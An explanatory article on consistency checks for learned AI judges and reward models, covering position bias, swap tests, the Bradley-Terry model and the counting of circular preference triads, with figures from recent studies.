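# Antisymmetry and transitivity in learned judges: consistency checks and training signals

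## What antisymmetry and transitivity require of a judge

Antisymmetry and transitivity are two consistency conditions for comparisons. Antisymmetry rules out calling x better than y and also y better than x. Transitivity requires anyone who puts x above y and y above z to put x above z as well, which rules out circles. Mathematicians, economists and statisticians worked out both conditions long before anyone applied them to machines. They matter for artificial intelligence because developers now leave much of their evaluation to learned judges, which are trained models that evaluate answers by scoring each one or choosing between two.

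Judges are mainly used to rank language models and to train them. For ranking, a judge compares different models' answers to the same questions, and the tally decides where each model stands on a leaderboard. Wrong verdicts misinform the leaderboard's readers. For training, reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that represents how good an output was. No simple program can compute one for an essay or a piece of advice, so a judge supplies it, and its wrong verdicts can become part of what the model learns. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built two sets of test answers that mirror these uses. In the easier set, the answers to each question come from six models of very different strength, much as on a leaderboard. In the harder set, all six answers come from one model, as they would in reinforcement learning, and the judge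 has to separate answers of nearly equal quality.

### Scores, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A scalar reward model gives each answer one number, r(x), without seeing the other answers. Its training data rarely contain such numbers, because, as Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, point out, it is much easier to collect preferences between two answers than grades for single ones. Developers therefore need a bridge from scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe as common practice in reward modelling for language models:

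P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A pairwise judge reads two answers together and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. It may be a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model prompted to output 1 or 2. The judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained at Meta write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Pairwise judging takes more computation than scoring each answer separately. Six answers need six scores from a scalar model, but they form 15 pairs, which require 30 verdicts if a tester wants each pair in both orders. However, a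 pairwise judge can compare the two answers directly.

Reading the two answers together also lets their order affect the verdict. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the architecture of language models. These models encode the position of every word, and causal attention lets each word draw only on the words before it. The model can therefore use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. Shuffling the order of the answers in the training data helps, but Zhang and colleagues describe the output as still highly asymmetric.

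### The conditions for plain verdicts

For a judge that must name a winner every time, antisymmetry means that the same answer wins in both orders. If the judge picks x when it reads x first, it must also pick x when it reads y first.

To check transitivity, we can draw the verdicts as a graph, with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines a judge as transitive if this graph contains no loops. The smallest loop has three answers, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) calls it by its older statistical name, a circular triad. If the judge has compared every pair, checking the triads is enough to detect any loop. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. Then a, b and c form a circular triad if c beats a, and a, c and d form one if a beats c. If some pairs are missing, the graph can contain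 a loop of four without any circular triad.

Ties make the conditions stricter. A tie must stay a tie after the swap, and ties must also be transitive, so if x ties with y and y ties with z, then x must tie with z. Transitivity of ties follows from the standard definition of strict preference, given in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026). Under that definition, if x is not better than y and y is not better than z, then x is not better than z. Two ties satisfy those premises in both directions, so neither x nor z can be better than the other.

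If a judge compares three answers in pairs and each comparison can be a win, a loss or a tie, there are 27 possible patterns of results. Thirteen of these are consistent rankings, with ties allowed. Of the other 14, two are full cycles, six have one tie (x beats y and y beats z, but x ties with z), and six have two ties (x ties with y and y ties with z, but x beats z). Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, call these cyclical, mixed and inequality violations, respectively. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, use only two classes, and their "circular" class also includes the one-tie patterns that Brocai and Becker call mixed.

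A sensible judge may not have to meet the demand on ties. Someone who cannot taste the difference between 7 and 8 grams of sugar, or between 8 and 9, may still prefer 9 grams to 7. Brocai and Becker make the same point about judges, who may find x and y too close to call, and y and z too, but still see the gap between x and z. A verdict of "tie" can mean "equal" or "I can't tell", and only the first meaning has to be transitive, but this ambiguity does not excuse full cycles.

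### Six verdicts on three answers

Suppose a judge compares three answers in every order and gives these verdicts:

| Read first | Read second | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| x | y | x |
| y | x | x |
| y | z | y |
| z | y | y |
| x | z | x |
| z | x | z |

The judge ranks x above y and y above z in both orders. For x and z, it picks whichever answer comes first, which is the only violation of antisymmetry. The flip rate (the share of pairs whose winner changes when the order is swapped) is therefore one in three. The judgments also contain a cycle, because the judge ranks x above y, y above z, and, in the last row, z above x.

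A tester who asks about each pair only once gets a consistent ranking of x, y, z if the prompt lists x before z, but a cycle if it lists z first. In the second case, the tester can't tell from the results that answer order played a part. A common remedy is to ask in both orders and record a disagreement as a tie. Here that removes the cycle but leaves x over y, y over z and x tied with z, which still violates transitivity.

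### The conditions for probabilities

Many judges do not give the same verdict every time, because language models usually sample their output. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) therefore defines a judging trial as a random function that returns a verdict given the question, the two answers, the wording of the prompt and settings such as answer order. Yagubyan put 29 questions to two OpenAI models 50 times each, shuffling the order of the answers. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against the same judge's majority on that question. The answer pairs were deliberately close, so this is more a stress test than a typical figure, but it shows why antisymmetry and transitivity need to be defined for probabilities.

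Let p(x,y) be the probability that the judge picks x when it reads x first and y second. Antisymmetry then requires

p(x,y) + p(y,x) = 1

Both terms give the chance that the answer in first place wins. A judge that always picks the first answer has a sum of 2, and one that always picks the second has a sum of 0, so the sum also shows which way a judge leans. (If ties are possible, each of the three outcomes must have the same probability in both orders.)

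A judge can meet this condition and still contradict itself. If p(x,y) = 0.7 and p(y,x) = 0.3, the sum is exactly 1, but two verdicts sampled once in each order will disagree 42 percent of the time. A judge can also violate the condition and still favour the same answer in both orders. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, x is the likelier winner in either order, so the majority verdict doesn't change, but the sum of 1.3 indicates a bias towards the first answer.

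Transitivity has several probabilistic forms. All of them need a single probability per pair, so a tester first averages over the two orders: q(x,y) = ½[p(x,y) + 1 − p(y,x)]. For an antisymmetric judge q equals p. Suppose now that q(x,y) and q(y,z) are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

q(x,z) ≥ ½

and strong stochastic transitivity that

q(x,z) ≥ max(q(x,y), q(y,z)).

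If x beats y 80 percent of the time and y beats z 70 percent of the time, the weak form of transitivity requires x to beat z at least 50 percent of the time, and the strong form requires at least 80 percent. The Bradley-Terry model gives an exact rate, because it multiplies the odds. Odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3 give 28 to 3, or about 90 percent.

The strong form is useful because it does not depend on the exact shape of the logistic curve. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that it holds for every model in which each answer has a hidden score, the judge adds independent noise from one common distribution to each score, and the answer with the higher total wins. If a judge's choice frequencies violate the strong form by more than chance allows, a single ranking plus such noise cannot explain them.

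Individual verdicts can form cycles even when the probabilities behind them are transitive. If three answers have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 and one verdict is drawn per pair, about 13 percent of the resulting sets of verdicts are cycles. If the scores are equal, the figure is 25 percent, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles. A cycle in a single round of verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the underlying preferences are intransitive.

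### One demand under several names

Order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies rankings, distinguishes *asymmetric* from *antisymmetric* relations, though machine learning tends to use the two words interchangeably. A relation is asymmetric if, whenever it holds from x to y, it cannot hold from y to x. Strict preference ("better than") is asymmetric, and Benavoli and Azzimonti use that word for it. A relation is antisymmetric if it can hold in both directions only when x and y are the same object, as with "at least as large as" among numbers. "At least as good as" may not be antisymmetric, because two different answers can tie.

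Machine learning borrows the term "antisymmetric" from functions and matrices, where it means f(x,y) = −f(y,x). *RewardUQ* (2026) applies it to both preference labels and probabilities. Zhang and colleagues use "skew-symmetric" instead, as do Lee and Chen (2025) in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*. Lee and Chen arrange the log-odds of every pairing in a matrix, where swapping two competitors reverses the sign of the entry. This is equivalent to their probabilities of beating each other adding up to one. Other writers use the terms "order invariance" or "positional consistency".

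Liu and colleagues call antisymmetry "commutativity". The names sound like opposites only because verdicts are encoded differently. Liu and colleagues' function returns the winner, so its value must stay the same when the answers are swapped. Feng and colleagues record +1 when the first answer wins, −1 when it loses and 0 for a tie, so their value must change sign. In both cases, the tester swaps the answers and checks whether the same one wins.

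### Which judges can break which condition

| Judge | Can swapping the order change the winner? | Can its verdicts form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model with fixed scores | No | No |
| Scores drawn afresh for each comparison | Yes, by chance | Yes |
| Skew-symmetric pairwise model | No | Yes |
| Prompted pairwise judge | Yes | Yes |

A judge that stores one score per answer and prefers the higher score cannot fail either test, because its verdicts follow the numerical order of the scores. Passing is therefore not evidence that the scores are good. A model that scored answers purely by length would pass, and so would one that gave each answer a random number and kept it. Pokharel and colleagues describe a similar case, a method that shuffles the candidates at random and then reports every comparison according to the shuffled order. They add that their consistency measures cannot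 detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

Built-in transitivity also limits what a judge can represent. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model imposes a total ordering and so cannot represent the circular preferences found in human judgments. Real contests can be intransitive too. In Lee and Chen's best predictive model of professional matches in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, more than 70 percent of triples of players violate stochastic transitivity. A cycle may therefore reflect something true about the preferences a judge learned, whereas a violation of antisymmetry is always a fault in the judge, because the order of presentation has no bearing on which answer is better. Skew-symmetric models accordingly allow cycles but enforce antisymmetry, by computing a score for each pair that changes sign when the answers swap places.

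A judge that outputs scores can still violate antisymmetry or transitivity. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one variant that reads both answers together and then writes a score for each. Those scores can change with the order of the answers and with the opponent, so this judge belongs in the last row of the table even though it outputs scores. Allowing ties between close scores can also cause violations. Wang and colleagues let users declare a tie whenever two scores lie within a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.4, a score of 4.0 ties with 4.3, and 4.3 ties with 4.6, but 4.6 beats 4.0, so indifference is not transitive.

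A judge that scores one answer at a time is guaranteed to be consistent only if each answer's score stays fixed, so Whitehouse and colleagues' description of such judges as "inherently consistent" doesn't hold when scores are resampled. A language model that samples new scores for every comparison can produce a cycle. For example, it may give x a 7 and y a 6, then y a 7 and z a 6, then z a 7 and x a 6. Swapping the order of the answers can also change the winner, but only by chance, since the model never sees which answer came first. Such reversals are likely when the answers' mean scores are close. In Yagubyan's data, the average gap between the two answers' mean scores on a ten-point scale was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

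Resampled scores also don't have to be transitive on average. Suppose x draws 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, y draws 1, 6 or 8, and z draws 3, 5 or 7. Every mean is 5, yet x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each in five cases out of nine, so even weak stochastic transitivity fails. This does not contradict the result that Chawla and colleagues cite, because their noise has the same distribution for every answer, while the noise here differs between answers. Averaging many draws into one stored score per answer restores antisymmetry and transitivity.

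### Checking without correct labels

Researchers are interested in both checks because they need no correct labels. The usual way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with human verdicts, which are expensive and often conflict. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates between human annotators of 66 and 63 percent on two widely used datasets. Their own test uses 19,500 verdicts, covering 650 questions with 15 pairs each in both orders. They estimate that it costs under $7 and takes under an hour, whereas having people do the same work would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days.

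Some tasks may have no answer key. Pokharel and colleagues study judges that rank homeless households for housing support and emergency patients for treatment. Their measure of circularity uses only the comparisons that the ranking already required, so an agency could compute it before acting on the ranking.

A contradiction also shows that the judge has made an error, even when nobody knows the right answer. In the example with six verdicts, x beats z in one row and z beats x in another, so at least one verdict is wrong whatever the true ranking is. Feng and colleagues generalise this by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change to make the whole set coherent. That count is a lower bound on the number of errors. In the example the bound is one, which is the actual number of errors if the true order is x, y, z. If the true order is z, y, x, the judge made five errors.

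## Testing a judge by swapping the order of the answers

Two papers from 2023 made the swap test for antisymmetry well known, as Yagubyan recounts. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. They found that GPT-4's verdicts broadly matched human preferences but showed position bias, a systematic tendency to favour the answer in one of the two positions. Peiyi Wang and colleagues catalogued this and other biases, and proposed running every comparison in both orders to correct for position bias. But they ran each condition only once, and one swap isn't enough to tell whether a verdict changed because of the order or by chance.

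### The procedure

The full test has four steps.

1. Ask the judge to compare x and y with x first, then with y first, and change nothing else in the prompt.
2. Repeat each order at least once with identical settings.
3. Translate every verdict from a place into an answer. "First" means x in one order and y in the other, while a tie stays a tie.
4. Count how often two runs in opposite orders pick different answers, which is the flip rate, and how often two runs in the same order do.

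A result can be very hard to interpret when the same label could mean either a position or an answer. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured "A" on 21 of 29 questions and attributes this to a bias towards the first position. But the order was random in every run, and the paper also uses "A" for the answers that GPT-4o-mini itself had written. On 8 of the 29 questions, all 50 verdicts agreed. If "A" meant the first position, the judge would have had to choose the same position all 50 times, regardless of which answer was there. "A" more likely meant GPT-4o-mini's answer, in which case the result reflects a preference for its own writing, an explanation that Yagubyan partly concedes.

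### Separating bias from noise

Let q₁ be the chance that the judge picks x when x comes first, and q₂ the chance that it picks x when x comes second. In the earlier notation, q₁ = p(x,y) and q₂ = 1 − p(y,x). If the runs are independent, two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability

flip rate = q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁) = q₁ + q₂ − 2q₁q₂

Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2q₁(1 − q₁) if x comes first and 2q₂(1 − q₂) if x comes second. The mean of these is

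repeat disagreement = q₁ + q₂ − q₁² − q₂²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

flip rate − repeat disagreement = q₁² + q₂² − 2q₁q₂ = (q₁ − q₂)²

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.6, the flip rate is 42 percent, while repeats in the same order disagree 33 percent of the time. The excess is 9 percentage points, or (0.9 − 0.6)², so most of the flips would have happened without any swap. An unbiased judge with q₁ = q₂ = 0.8 still flips 32 percent of the time, but its repeats disagree at the same rate, so the excess is zero.

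Comparisons should be repeated in both orders, because the rate at which repeats disagree can differ between them. In the first example, repeats disagree 18 percent of the time with x first and 48 percent with x second. Repeating only with x first would give an excess of 24 points, while repeating only with x second would give minus 6.

The method also works when the judge can declare a tie. The probability of each verdict (x, y or a tie) may differ between the two orders, and the excess is half the sum of the squares of these three differences. Two runs per order are enough for an unbiased estimate, because they give four comparisons between orders and one within each order. The estimate for a single pair of answers is very rough and can even be negative, so testers should average over many pairs.

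Shuffling the order from run to run, as Yagubyan did, doesn't separate bias from noise. A judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.6 picks x in 75 percent of shuffled runs, and so does an unbiased judge with a 75 percent chance in each order. A judge that always picks the first answer shown picks each answer half the time, as if choosing at random. More runs reduce only the noise. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the 50-run majority 86.6 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent took a majority vote over 11 runs. If all the runs use one order, the majority converges on the answer the judge is more likely to pick in that order, even if position bias is the reason.

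Testers often try to remove noise by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's sampling, to zero. This reduced the share of minority verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) also found that judges from two model families changed their verdicts between reruns at temperature zero, with all settings fixed. Yagubyan suspects that the servers cause the remaining variation, since batching and rounding can vary between calls. Repeating runs is therefore worthwhile even at temperature zero.

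Noise levels differ a lot between models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten models to label the sentiment of 200 film-review sentences on a five-point scale. They ran the same prompt twice to measure noise, then reversed the numbering of the scale to see how many labels changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never changed its label on a repeat but changed 10.5 percent of its labels when the scale was reversed. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16 percent on a repeat and 21 percent on reversal, so its raw flip rate was twice Claude's but its excess over noise was about half as large. The reversal effect significantly exceeded the noise for six of the ten models. Labelling sentiment isn't the same task as judging answers, but these results show how misleading a raw flip rate can be.

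### Opposite biases can cancel out

A simpler check is to count how often the answer shown first wins across all pairs and both orders. Without position bias, the share should be 50 percent. On a single pair the expected share is ½ + ½(q₁ − q₂), so bias towards the first position on some pairs can cancel bias towards the second on others.

Suppose that on half the pairs the judge picks x with probability 0.8 when x is first and 0.4 when it is second, and that on the other half these probabilities are reversed. The first answer wins 70 percent of the time in one half and 30 percent in the other, so the average is 50 percent and hides the position bias. But the flip rate is 56 percent on every pair, while repeated judgments in the same order disagree only 40 percent of the time. This 16-point excess reveals the bias because it is the square of the 0.4 difference between the two probabilities,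 so biases in opposite directions don't cancel.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated political science studies with a model that compares statements in pairs. Swapping the statements changed the winner in 8.8 percent of pairs in one study and 8.5 percent in another. Noise can explain little of this, since replaying 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6 percent of the time. In the first study the model leaned towards the second statement by 3.6 percentage points, but in the second its average lean was only 0.3 points. Judged by that average alone, the model would look almost unbiased in the second study, although swapping changed the winner about as often as in the first. The paper infers that the bias depends on the question and is not a fixed trait of the model.

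Overall winners can hide even more position bias. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the same candidate model won all ten reruns in both orders, and verdicts were about equally unstable in each. The paper concludes that position bias was absent for that pair of models, but neither observation is strong evidence for this. As the paper acknowledges, one candidate came from a stronger tier, and a much better model can win in both orders despite considerable bias. Equal instability is also compatible with bias. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.1, repeats within each order disagree 18 percent of the time, but the flip rate between orders is 82 percent.

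### Measuring the size of the position effect

The flip rate also depends on how close the answers are in quality, which makes it hard to compare across datasets. A logistic model deals with this by adding a position effect to the Bradley-Terry model:

logit p(x,y) = d + b

logit p(y,x) = −d + b

Here logit(t) = ln(t / (1 − t)) is the inverse of the logistic function, d is the judge's estimate of the quality gap between x and y, and b is the position effect, which is positive if the judge favours the answer shown first and negative if it favours the second. Swapping the answers changes the sign of d but not of b, so b is half the sum of the two logits and d is half their difference. If p(x,y) = 0.9 and p(y,x) = 0.4, the logits are 2.20 and −0.41, so b is about 0.90 and d about 1.30. With only the first order, the tester would know that d + b is 2.20 but could not work out d and b separately.

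The same position effect can produce very different flip rates. A judge with b = 0.9 flips 59 percent of the time when the answers are equally good, but only 12 percent when d is 3. A judge will therefore look less consistent on a dataset of mostly close pairs than on a dataset with obvious winners.

Judges that give graded verdicts allow a similar calculation. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts five verdicts to numbers, from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better", where A is the answer shown first. Half the sum over the two orders is the position effect, and half the difference is the preference. If a judge gives +2 in one order and 0 in the other, the position effect and the preference are both 1. This calculation treats the steps between verdicts as equal, and it can go wrong at the ends of the scale, where a judge can't express a stronger view.

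One result in that paper also suggests that showing a judge two copies of the same answer can miss position bias, because the judge may recognise that the texts are identical. DeepSeek called such pairs a tie 95.8 percent of the time, but when the answers differed, it favoured the one shown second by a third of a point on the same five-verdict scale.

### Position effects in DIAL and BayesJudge

In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted the logistic model to 21 judges, 18 with downloadable weights and 3 commercial. They collected more than 410,000 verdicts in both orders on three datasets that also contain human preferences. Each judge has its own position effect b and a separate score for each competing language model, so d is the difference between two of that judge's scores. The fitted position effects varied widely in size and direction, and judges with larger effects generally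 contradicted themselves more often after a swap.

The model's b can be estimated without judging every pair in both orders. Suppose x comes first against y, y first against z, and z first against x. The scores cancel when the three logits are added, leaving 3b. Comparing each pair among three answers once is enough, whichever answer comes first in each comparison. But this calculation assumes transitivity. If a judge preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, the calculation would count those preferences as part of b, the pull towards first place. Swapping each pair avoids the problem, because the same two answers appear in both comparisons.

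Ignoring order can make a model's predictions worse when most verdicts come from one order. Cai and colleagues took the five judges that contradicted themselves most and kept only 5 percent of their swapped verdicts. A fit that ignored order then predicted human preferences much less well, while the fits with a position effect stayed stable. The constant b is a simplification, since the effect can vary from pair to pair, so the team also simulated judges with varying effects. Even with a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, the typical error in estimating a judge's average effect was 0.11, up from 0.04 with no variation. The model can therefore recover the average, but an average near zero doesn't rule out strong and opposite effects on individual pairs. The team also discarded ties, which made up 7 to 11 percent of verdicts, and notes that ties can have position effects too.

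*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ties. Its statistical model combines verdicts from people and language models to jointly estimate how good each answer is, how reliable each human rater is, and how strongly each judge responds to position. The paper tests three judges at temperature zero on pairs of news summaries. The table gives the judges' position effects on the scale used above, where they are twice the paper's figures, and shows what happened to the verdicts after a swap.

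| Judge | Position effect b | Picked first place both times | Picked second place both times | Other inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The paper doesn't give the number of pairs behind these counts, but its dataset has 1,000. If Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them all, it was inconsistent on about nine in ten. Leaving ties aside, its estimated position effect implies it would pick the second of two equally good summaries 99 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 55 percent for DeepSeek. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also among the five most inconsistent judges in Cai and colleagues' chatbot data, so its poor result isn't confined to news summaries.

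Although the table has no repeats, noise cannot explain the results for Claude or GPT-4o-mini. An unbiased judge is as likely to pick first place twice by chance as second place twice, so its flips should divide about evenly, far from a split of 1 to 794. DeepSeek probably has a small position bias too. If the pairs are independent, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as its 38 to 68 only about once in 200 tries. This casts some doubt on the paper's description of DeepSeek as effectively free of position bias, which rests on an uncertainty range that includes zero.

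BayesJudge may also underestimate strong position effects. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated verdicts, it correctly found almost no effect for an unbiased judge, but it estimated an effect of 2.8 for a judge whose true effect was 4.0 on the scale used here.

### Consistent accuracy and the newest judges

When the right answers are known, a tester can also measure consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. A judge that guesses at random scores 25 percent. If there are no ties, the judge gets every flipped pair right in one order and wrong in the other, so its ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, equals its consistent accuracy plus half its flip rate.

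*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to some of the newest judges. It paired each of 1,858 experiment designs from published machine learning papers with a copy that had one methodological flaw added, typically by changing about 2 percent of the text, and asked the judge to pick the sounder design. The strongest judges, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, averaged 86 to 88 percent accuracy and were right in both orders on 78 to 79 percent of the pairs, which implies a flip rate of about 16 to 18 percent. (Fable 5's score uses Opus 5's verdicts on the 7.8 percent of items that Fable 5 declined.) The older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 66 percent and was right in both orders on only 43 percent of the pairs. It flipped on about 46 percent and was wrong in both orders on only about 11 percent, so most of its failures were contradictions.

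Ebadian and colleagues read the gap between the two accuracies as sensitivity to position, but they mostly ran each order once, so the gap includes noise. An unbiased judge with a 66 percent chance of being right on every item would be right in both orders on 44 percent of them, almost exactly Opus 4.6's score. But this explanation requires all the items to be equally hard, because variation in difficulty raises an unbiased judge's consistent accuracy. Better evidence for a position effect is that when models were right in only one order, the sound design often came first in that order. A separate model checked the reasoning behind Opus 4.6's correct answers on such items and found that it had identified the planted flaw 92 percent of the time, so it could evidently spot flaws that it missed in the other order.

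These flip rates probably overstate what users would see on ordinary comparisons. The researchers had removed items that a subset of the models solved in both orders, and consistency falls on harder tasks. They also estimate that 14 percent of the items are invalid, so some apparent errors may not be errors.

Flip rates can be higher still when ties are allowed, because a change from a win to a tie also counts. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers containing advertisements on six criteria. The judges changed an average of 31 percent of their verdicts after a swap, and the most stable judge changed 24 percent. The average was 34 percent when the advertisements were unlabeled and 29 percent when they were labeled. These figures do not separate noise from bias.

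### Order effects in single-answer grading

Scoring one answer at a time removes the effect of answer order, but other order effects can remain. A grading prompt often includes a rubric, a list of the possible scores with a description of each, which turns grading into a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour options in particular positions in the rubric.

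A simple swap isn't enough for five options, so the test used ten orderings in which every score appeared twice in each place. Each score started two of the lists, one ascending and one descending, and both wrapped round at the end of the scale. If a judge's choice depends only on the quality of the answer, it should pick each place 20 percent of the time across the ten orderings, however good or bad the answers are.

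The six judges departed from this in different directions. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4 percent of the time and the first only 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, picking it 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20 percent of the time, though here too opposite biases can cancel out in an average. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

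These effects can change which answer wins. When Xu and colleagues ranked several answers to the same prompt, reordering the rubric changed the top answer on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Averaging scores over different orderings places each option in each position equally often, but it clearly improved agreement with human ratings only for some judges, mainly those with a strong bias.

Swapping the answers would not reveal this fault, because stored scores pass that test whatever order the rubric was in. A tester has to reorder the rubric to find the fault.

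## Counting cycles in a judge's preferences

Testing transitivity requires verdicts on at least three answers, while a swap test needs only two. Testers usually run a round robin, in which the judge compares every pair of answers in a set. Counting the cycles in the graph of its verdicts shows how far they are from a consistent ranking.

### Kendall and Babington Smith's formula

Nobody has to trace the loops by hand. In 1940, the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith showed that the number of circular triples depends only on how many comparisons each answer won. Without ties, any three answers form either a ranking or a circle. In a ranking, one answer beats the other two. In a circle, each answer wins once, so none beats both of the others. An answer with w wins beats both members of C(w,2) = w(w − 1)/2 pairs, so it heads that many ranked triples. Adding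 these numbers over all answers counts every ranked triple exactly once, and the remaining triples are circular:

circular triples = C(n,3) − Σ C(w,2)

Here n is the number of answers, and C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of triples.

Suppose six answers finish a round robin with 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. They form 20 triples. In the same order, the answers beat both others in 10, 6, 1, 1, 0 and 0 triples. That makes 18 ranked triples, so the other two are circular. Six answers can produce at most eight circular triples, when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. Kendall and Babington Smith used this maximum to define a coefficient of consistence, which is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 here.

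The count doesn't show where the cycles are. In this example, the top answer beat all five others and the runner-up beat the remaining four, so both cycles are among the bottom four. Wins of 4, 4, 3, 3, 1 and 0 also give two circular triples, but these are among the top four. No answer then beats all the others. A developer who uses the judge to pick the best of six answers has a problem only in the second case.

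### Larger sets contain more cycles

A judge that flips a coin for every verdict makes 25 percent of triples circular on average, regardless of the number of answers. But the share of sets with at least one cycle rises steeply with the number of answers, because only n! of the 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of verdicts are rankings. With four answers, 24 of the 64 patterns are rankings, so 62.5 percent of sets contain a cycle, and with eight answers almost all do.

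The same thing happens with better judges. Suppose there is a true ranking and each verdict independently contradicts it with probability e. A triple is then circular with probability e(1 − e), and the share of sets with a cycle is as follows.

| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Circular triples | Sets of 4 with a cycle | Sets of 6 with a cycle | Sets of 8 with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 19% |
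| 5% | 4.8% | 14% | 39% | 65% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 25% | 63% | 88% |
| 50% | 25% | 62.5% | 97.8% | over 99.9% |

Real judges make more errors on close pairs, so their errors are not spread this evenly. But the table shows why a set-level rate is hard to interpret without the set's size.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles on four criteria, including coherence and fluency. On average, 0.8 to 4.1 percent of triples were circular, depending on the judge and the criterion, but 33 to 67 percent of the documents had at least one circular triple. Gupta and Kumar argue that inconsistency is widespread despite the low averages.

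Much of this gap comes from the number of triples per document. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so Llama 3.1 70B's rate of 0.8 percent on coherence means nearly one circular triple for every two documents. A third of its documents contained at least one, but those documents averaged only 1.3 and none had more than two, so calling a third of the documents unreliable overstates the problem here.

Mistral Small's results on coherence support Gupta and Kumar's warning better. On average, 4.1 percent of its triples were circular, but on one document 17 of the 56 were. Coin flips would produce 14 on average, and the maximum is 20, so the judge had no usable ranking of those summaries. Neither the average nor the share of affected documents would reveal this, which is why Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting the whole distribution across documents. Their 40,320 calls compared each pair three times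 in the same order, so position bias may have contributed to the cycles.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a cycle incidence rate, the share of questions on which a judge's verdicts contain at least one cycle. Every question has four answers. On questions from RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models, the rate ranged from 5.0 percent for GPT-5.2 to 8.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, both from late 2025.

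These figures are far lower than Gupta and Kumar's 33 to 67 percent, but the sets are half the size. Four answers form four triples, of which at most two can be circular. If there are no ties, the share of circular triples is therefore between a quarter and a half of the cycle incidence rate. That is 1.3 to 2.5 percent of triples for GPT-5.2 and 2.1 to 4.1 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, compared with Gupta and Kumar's 0.8 to 4.1 percent. The two papers' results are thus much closer when measured by triples than by cycle incidence, though the match may be partly luck because they used different tasks and judges.

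### Ties can raise or lower the rate

The effect of ties depends on the measure. In the cycle incidence rate, a tie produces no arrow, so a judge that declares more ties has fewer opportunities to form a cycle, and one that always declares a tie scores zero. Liu and colleagues tried several prompts with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Three prompts that asked for clear winners gave rates of 5.7 to 6.7 percent, while one that told the judge to choose a tie whenever in doubt gave 2.3 percent. Because more ties can lower the rate on their own, this drop does not show that the judge's preferences became more coherent.

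Other measures also count the tie violations described earlier, such as x tying with y and y with z while x beats z. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues use a non-transitivity ratio, which is the share of sets of k answers that contain any violation. They compare each pair in both orders, and their baseline method records a tie when the two results disagree.

The two approaches can give very different results for the same verdicts, as a judge that flips coins shows. If it never declares a tie itself, its two verdicts on a pair disagree half the time, so half the pairs end up tied. Only 12 percent of four-answer sets then contain a cycle, but 94 percent violate transitivity once ties count.

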